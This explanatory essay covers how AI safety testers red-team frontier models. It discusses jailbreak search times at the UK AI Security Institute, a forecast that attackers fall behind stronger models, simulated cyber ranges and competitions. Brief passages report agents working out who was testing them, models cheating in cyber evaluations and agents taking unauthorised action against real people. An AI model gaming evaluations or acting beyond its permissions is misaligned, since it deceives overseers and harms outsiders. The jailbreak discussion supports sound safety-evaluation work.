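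The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and people have had more practice using them. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Trials like this can't keep up with model releases. The participants put in more than 22,000 hours, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A developer that wants an answer before a release could run a shorter trial and count the steps people complete, which can show differences that a pass-or-fail result would miss. The developer would then need evidence that people who get further in a few days are also more likely to finish.

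## Why finding flaws takes more skill and time

Testers need enough knowledge of the subject to judge a model's answers, and enough knowledge of models and their safeguards to obtain those answers in the first place. A virologist, for example, may see at once that a model's laboratory advice would fail, but not know how to get past the model's refusal to give any.

Testers need more of this second skill than they used to. Developers have added layers of safeguards, so a request that gets past the model's training may still set off a classifier. Models can also work on a task for hours, and testers who want to see the result have to build a realistic setting for it. The model may also work out what the testers are doing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of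 the institute's research activities.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's trends report of December 2025 describes how the institute's red team tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the first model. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Once found, both attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate.

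The UK government called the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but that figure covers only two models and one subject. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported times of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said the latest models from different companies could take from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences and which subjects it chooses to defend.

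Fewer search times are available from 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

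The six-hour search in 2026 concerned cyber misuse, while the seven-hour figure was for biology. AISI had often found jailbreaks outside biology much more quickly, so OpenAI may have made its cyber safeguards far stronger than earlier ones, even though six hours is slightly less than seven.

### What a longer search means

A search can take longer because the safeguards are better or because the testers have less experience with that kind of model. A team that has spent two years testing chatbots may need a day to learn how an agent's safeguards work, while a team that already knows them may finish in an hour. Testers also got past the safeguards of the first model in AISI's comparison in 10 minutes partly because its weakness was already public.

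Luck also has a large effect, and AISI gives only one time for each model. Suppose a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of a search. If two models are equally hard to break, the probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + r).

For r = 40 this is 2.4%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain AISI's result. But if the second model were really five times as hard to break, the probability of a gap that large would be 1 / (1 + 40/5), or 11%. The second model was probably harder to break, but the figure of 40 is a very rough estimate of how much harder.

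Testers could separate the two explanations by including an old model and comparing how long it takes to find a flaw with how long it took before. If a new team needs seven hours to find a flaw in a model that once took 10 minutes, the team lacks something the earlier one had. Testers could also give the new model to a second team with different experience.

The developer can check most directly whether a safeguard slowed the search by switching off one safeguard at a time and having testers with similar experience search again. If the search takes seven hours with the classifier and 10 minutes without it, the classifier accounts for most of the delay. A developer that mistakes a slow team for a strong safeguard will underestimate the risk in any safety case that uses search effort as an input.

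### A forecast based on the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict when testers will fall behind the models they test. They used language models as attackers, with four published methods that imitate human red-teamers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safeguards, because models with safety training often refuse to help with red teaming.

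Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate model judged the answers, and Panfilov and colleagues kept the best result from the four methods. They measured the capability of attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

To compare an attacker's score a with a target's score t, they used the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is

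δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and for each target they fitted a straight line to the attackers' results:

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their test scores. Attacks worked less often against more capable targets, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. After the researchers excluded four early Llama models from Meta, target scores explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target. The excluded models resisted attack much better than expected from their scores, probably because of unusually strict safety training.

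For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They used the median line across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Share of requests the human gets answered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

They concluded that any attacker whose ability stays fixed, such as a person, will become less effective as models improve. But the benchmark is poor at measuring models far above human level. A few errors in the official answers could hide the difference between scores of 95% and 99%, which has a huge effect on the forecast.

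In the same study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion, though they admit that a correlation can't establish this. If they are right, expertise in chemistry gives an attacker no special advantage in getting a model to discuss it.

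### Human successes after the forecast

People have kept breaking models since the forecast appeared. In 2026, AISI broke a much stronger model than those in the study with a six-hour search. AISI most likely also found the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These successes don't refute the forecast, because it covers only 25 tries at each request and assumes every request starts from scratch. A human team can search for hours and apply what it learns from one request to the next. Suppose the team has an 11% chance with each request, as in the table. If the chances are independent, it has a 99.7% chance of getting an answer to at least one of 50 requests. Even at 0.7% per request, it has a 29% chance. The team can then try to extend that success to the other requests. Panfilov and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this ability to learn and transfer.

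The successes do count against the broader conclusion that human testers will soon be of little use. So does an AISI comparison in which models' scores on GPQA, the science benchmark, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on the effort companies put into them.

The two results are compatible. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from very small models to leading ones, and a relation that is clear across that range can almost disappear among models of similar ability. Newer models also tend to have had more safety work, which may explain some of the resistance that the researchers attribute to capability. Their experiment involved no human participants.

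The forecast is therefore most believable for one person working alone with unchanged methods and little time. A proper test would give the same people a fixed number of attempts on several models that differ in capability but have the same safeguards.

### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

To test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

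Simulated networks of this kind, called cyber ranges, are hard to build. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that ordinary hacking puzzles usually run on a few connected Linux systems, and a player wins by finding a hidden piece of text. A realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls, false leads, working security monitors and clues that make sense across the whole network. Ghanem thinks few good ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

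Running the test takes many attempts and a lot of computing. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Because ten attempts are few, this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The model was also still making progress when it reached the token limit, so its score depends partly on that limit.

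Testers can use intermediate goals to score partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version with five runs per model and 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. AISI cites this as evidence that a model's abilities can change between releases. The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself, because two versions with the same 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

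Testers then have to find out why a model succeeded or failed. The earlier version had failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, before it reached the industrial equipment. Its score of zero was therefore weak evidence of how well it could attack such equipment, but only someone who examined the run could know that. Testers also have to check that a success is real. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has since published Transect, a tool to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

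Testers must also prevent the model from acting outside the test. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then strengthened the security of its test environment and said more work remained.

### A harder range that fell at the first use

The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

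AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed on its hardened cyber range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The fastest run took a little over five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

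Running the test therefore cost little compared with the months of specialist work needed to build it. Testers can still use the range to measure weaker models, but they can now tell which of the two Astra models is more capable only by comparing their time and cost.

Interpreting the result also took expertise. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break through the outer part of the network first. The models had no safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. But the models also devised new techniques and ran kinds of experiments that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. To judge how far such a result applies to real companies, testers have to understand attacks they did not plan and may never have seen.

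### What automated attackers can take over

Automated attackers can try far more prompts than people can, and they improve as models improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The New York Times report describes four AISI experts who first tried to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model themselves. When it refused, they used their own software, which eventually succeeded. The software reduced the work of attacking the model, but the experts had to build it first.

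Developers can run the strongest automated attackers because they have their newest models without safeguards and enough computing power for searches like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 700,000 GPU hours. Outsiders often depend on open models, which they can use without a company's permission. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the relation Panfilov and colleagues found holds, an outsider's automated attacker will often be weaker than its target. Searches that use little computing power are still useful for finding poorly defended models, as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed.

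People are still needed to invent new approaches. Panfilov and colleagues note that people discover some strategies that automated systems don't, and that these strategies work on many models once found. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's tests, the expert's combinations were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more areas of risk. People also have to check the AI graders that decide which attacks worked.

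### Large competitions

A public competition brings in people a company would never think of hiring. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures appear to come from a public contest that AISI worked on with Gray Swan. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, though a few skilled entrants may account for many of the successes.

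Competitions can also find skilled testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise open to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose a team from the 30 top scorers for a second exercise, held in person. A related event in Singapore covered nine countries and languages. This breadth is useful because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, most company employees who do red teaming know little about other cultures, languages, law or ethics.

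The tasks in the US exercise were mild. Participants tried to get harmful food advice, faulty travel plans and film spoilers. An organiser can't give questions about biological weapons to hundreds of strangers, so an open contest works better for finding skilled people and new techniques than for measuring the most dangerous abilities. Large developers and governments can pay for the platform, prizes and grading. Kennedy and colleagues argue that publicly organised exercises would also help small companies that can't run their own. Specialists still have to set the tasks and examine the unusual results.

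### Pairing subject experts with jailbreak specialists

Few people are good at both virology and jailbreaking, so an obvious answer is to use a mixed team. Panfilov and colleagues provide some evidence that the work can be divided. They kept two attackers fixed and changed the model that scored the answers during the attack. A better scoring model picked better prompts, but the success rate counted over all 25 tries hardly changed.

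This suggests that a jailbreak specialist can do much of the searching alone and bring in a scientist afterwards to assess the answers. However, the experiment used small attacking models, and it measured whether the target complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work. A specialist who can't recognise a useless answer may spend a day improving the jailbreak that produced it, so the scientist should look at a few early results.

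A mixed team is expensive because it needs two kinds of scarce expert. AISI can assemble one from its staff of about 100, who include intelligence officers, academics and former technology workers. It has £360 million in government funding, while the Indian Express reports that its US counterpart has about $10 million this year. A small company would have to hire outside testers or rely on the developer's results.

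### Evaluators inside companies

Governments or independent organisations could also place their own evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could follow a model through its development, test it without safeguards and check that a repair is in the version customers receive. AISI could not make that last check for GPT-5.5. Ghanem says AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, which leaves little room to build a new test or investigate a surprising failure.

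Inside access would make the safeguard comparison described earlier much easier. If the developer switched off the classifier, the evaluator could repeat the search and see how much time the classifier had added. Someone with access to the company's records could also learn how many testers had tried and failed, which the public rarely finds out.

But embedding evaluators doesn't create more experts. Kennedy and colleagues observe that most people who can do expert red teaming on a large scale already work for AI companies. If five developers each needed six evaluators (invented figures), the 30 evaluators would equal almost a third of AISI's staff. Governments would have to compete with the companies to hire them, and an evaluator who worked at only one company would have no direct experience of how its safeguards compare with other companies' safeguards.

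The evaluators would also depend on the company for access and might hesitate to criticise people they work with every day. They would need an outside employer and the right to report to it without the company's approval. That employer could move them between companies every year or so, although each company would want to be assured that they would not take its secrets to a competitor.
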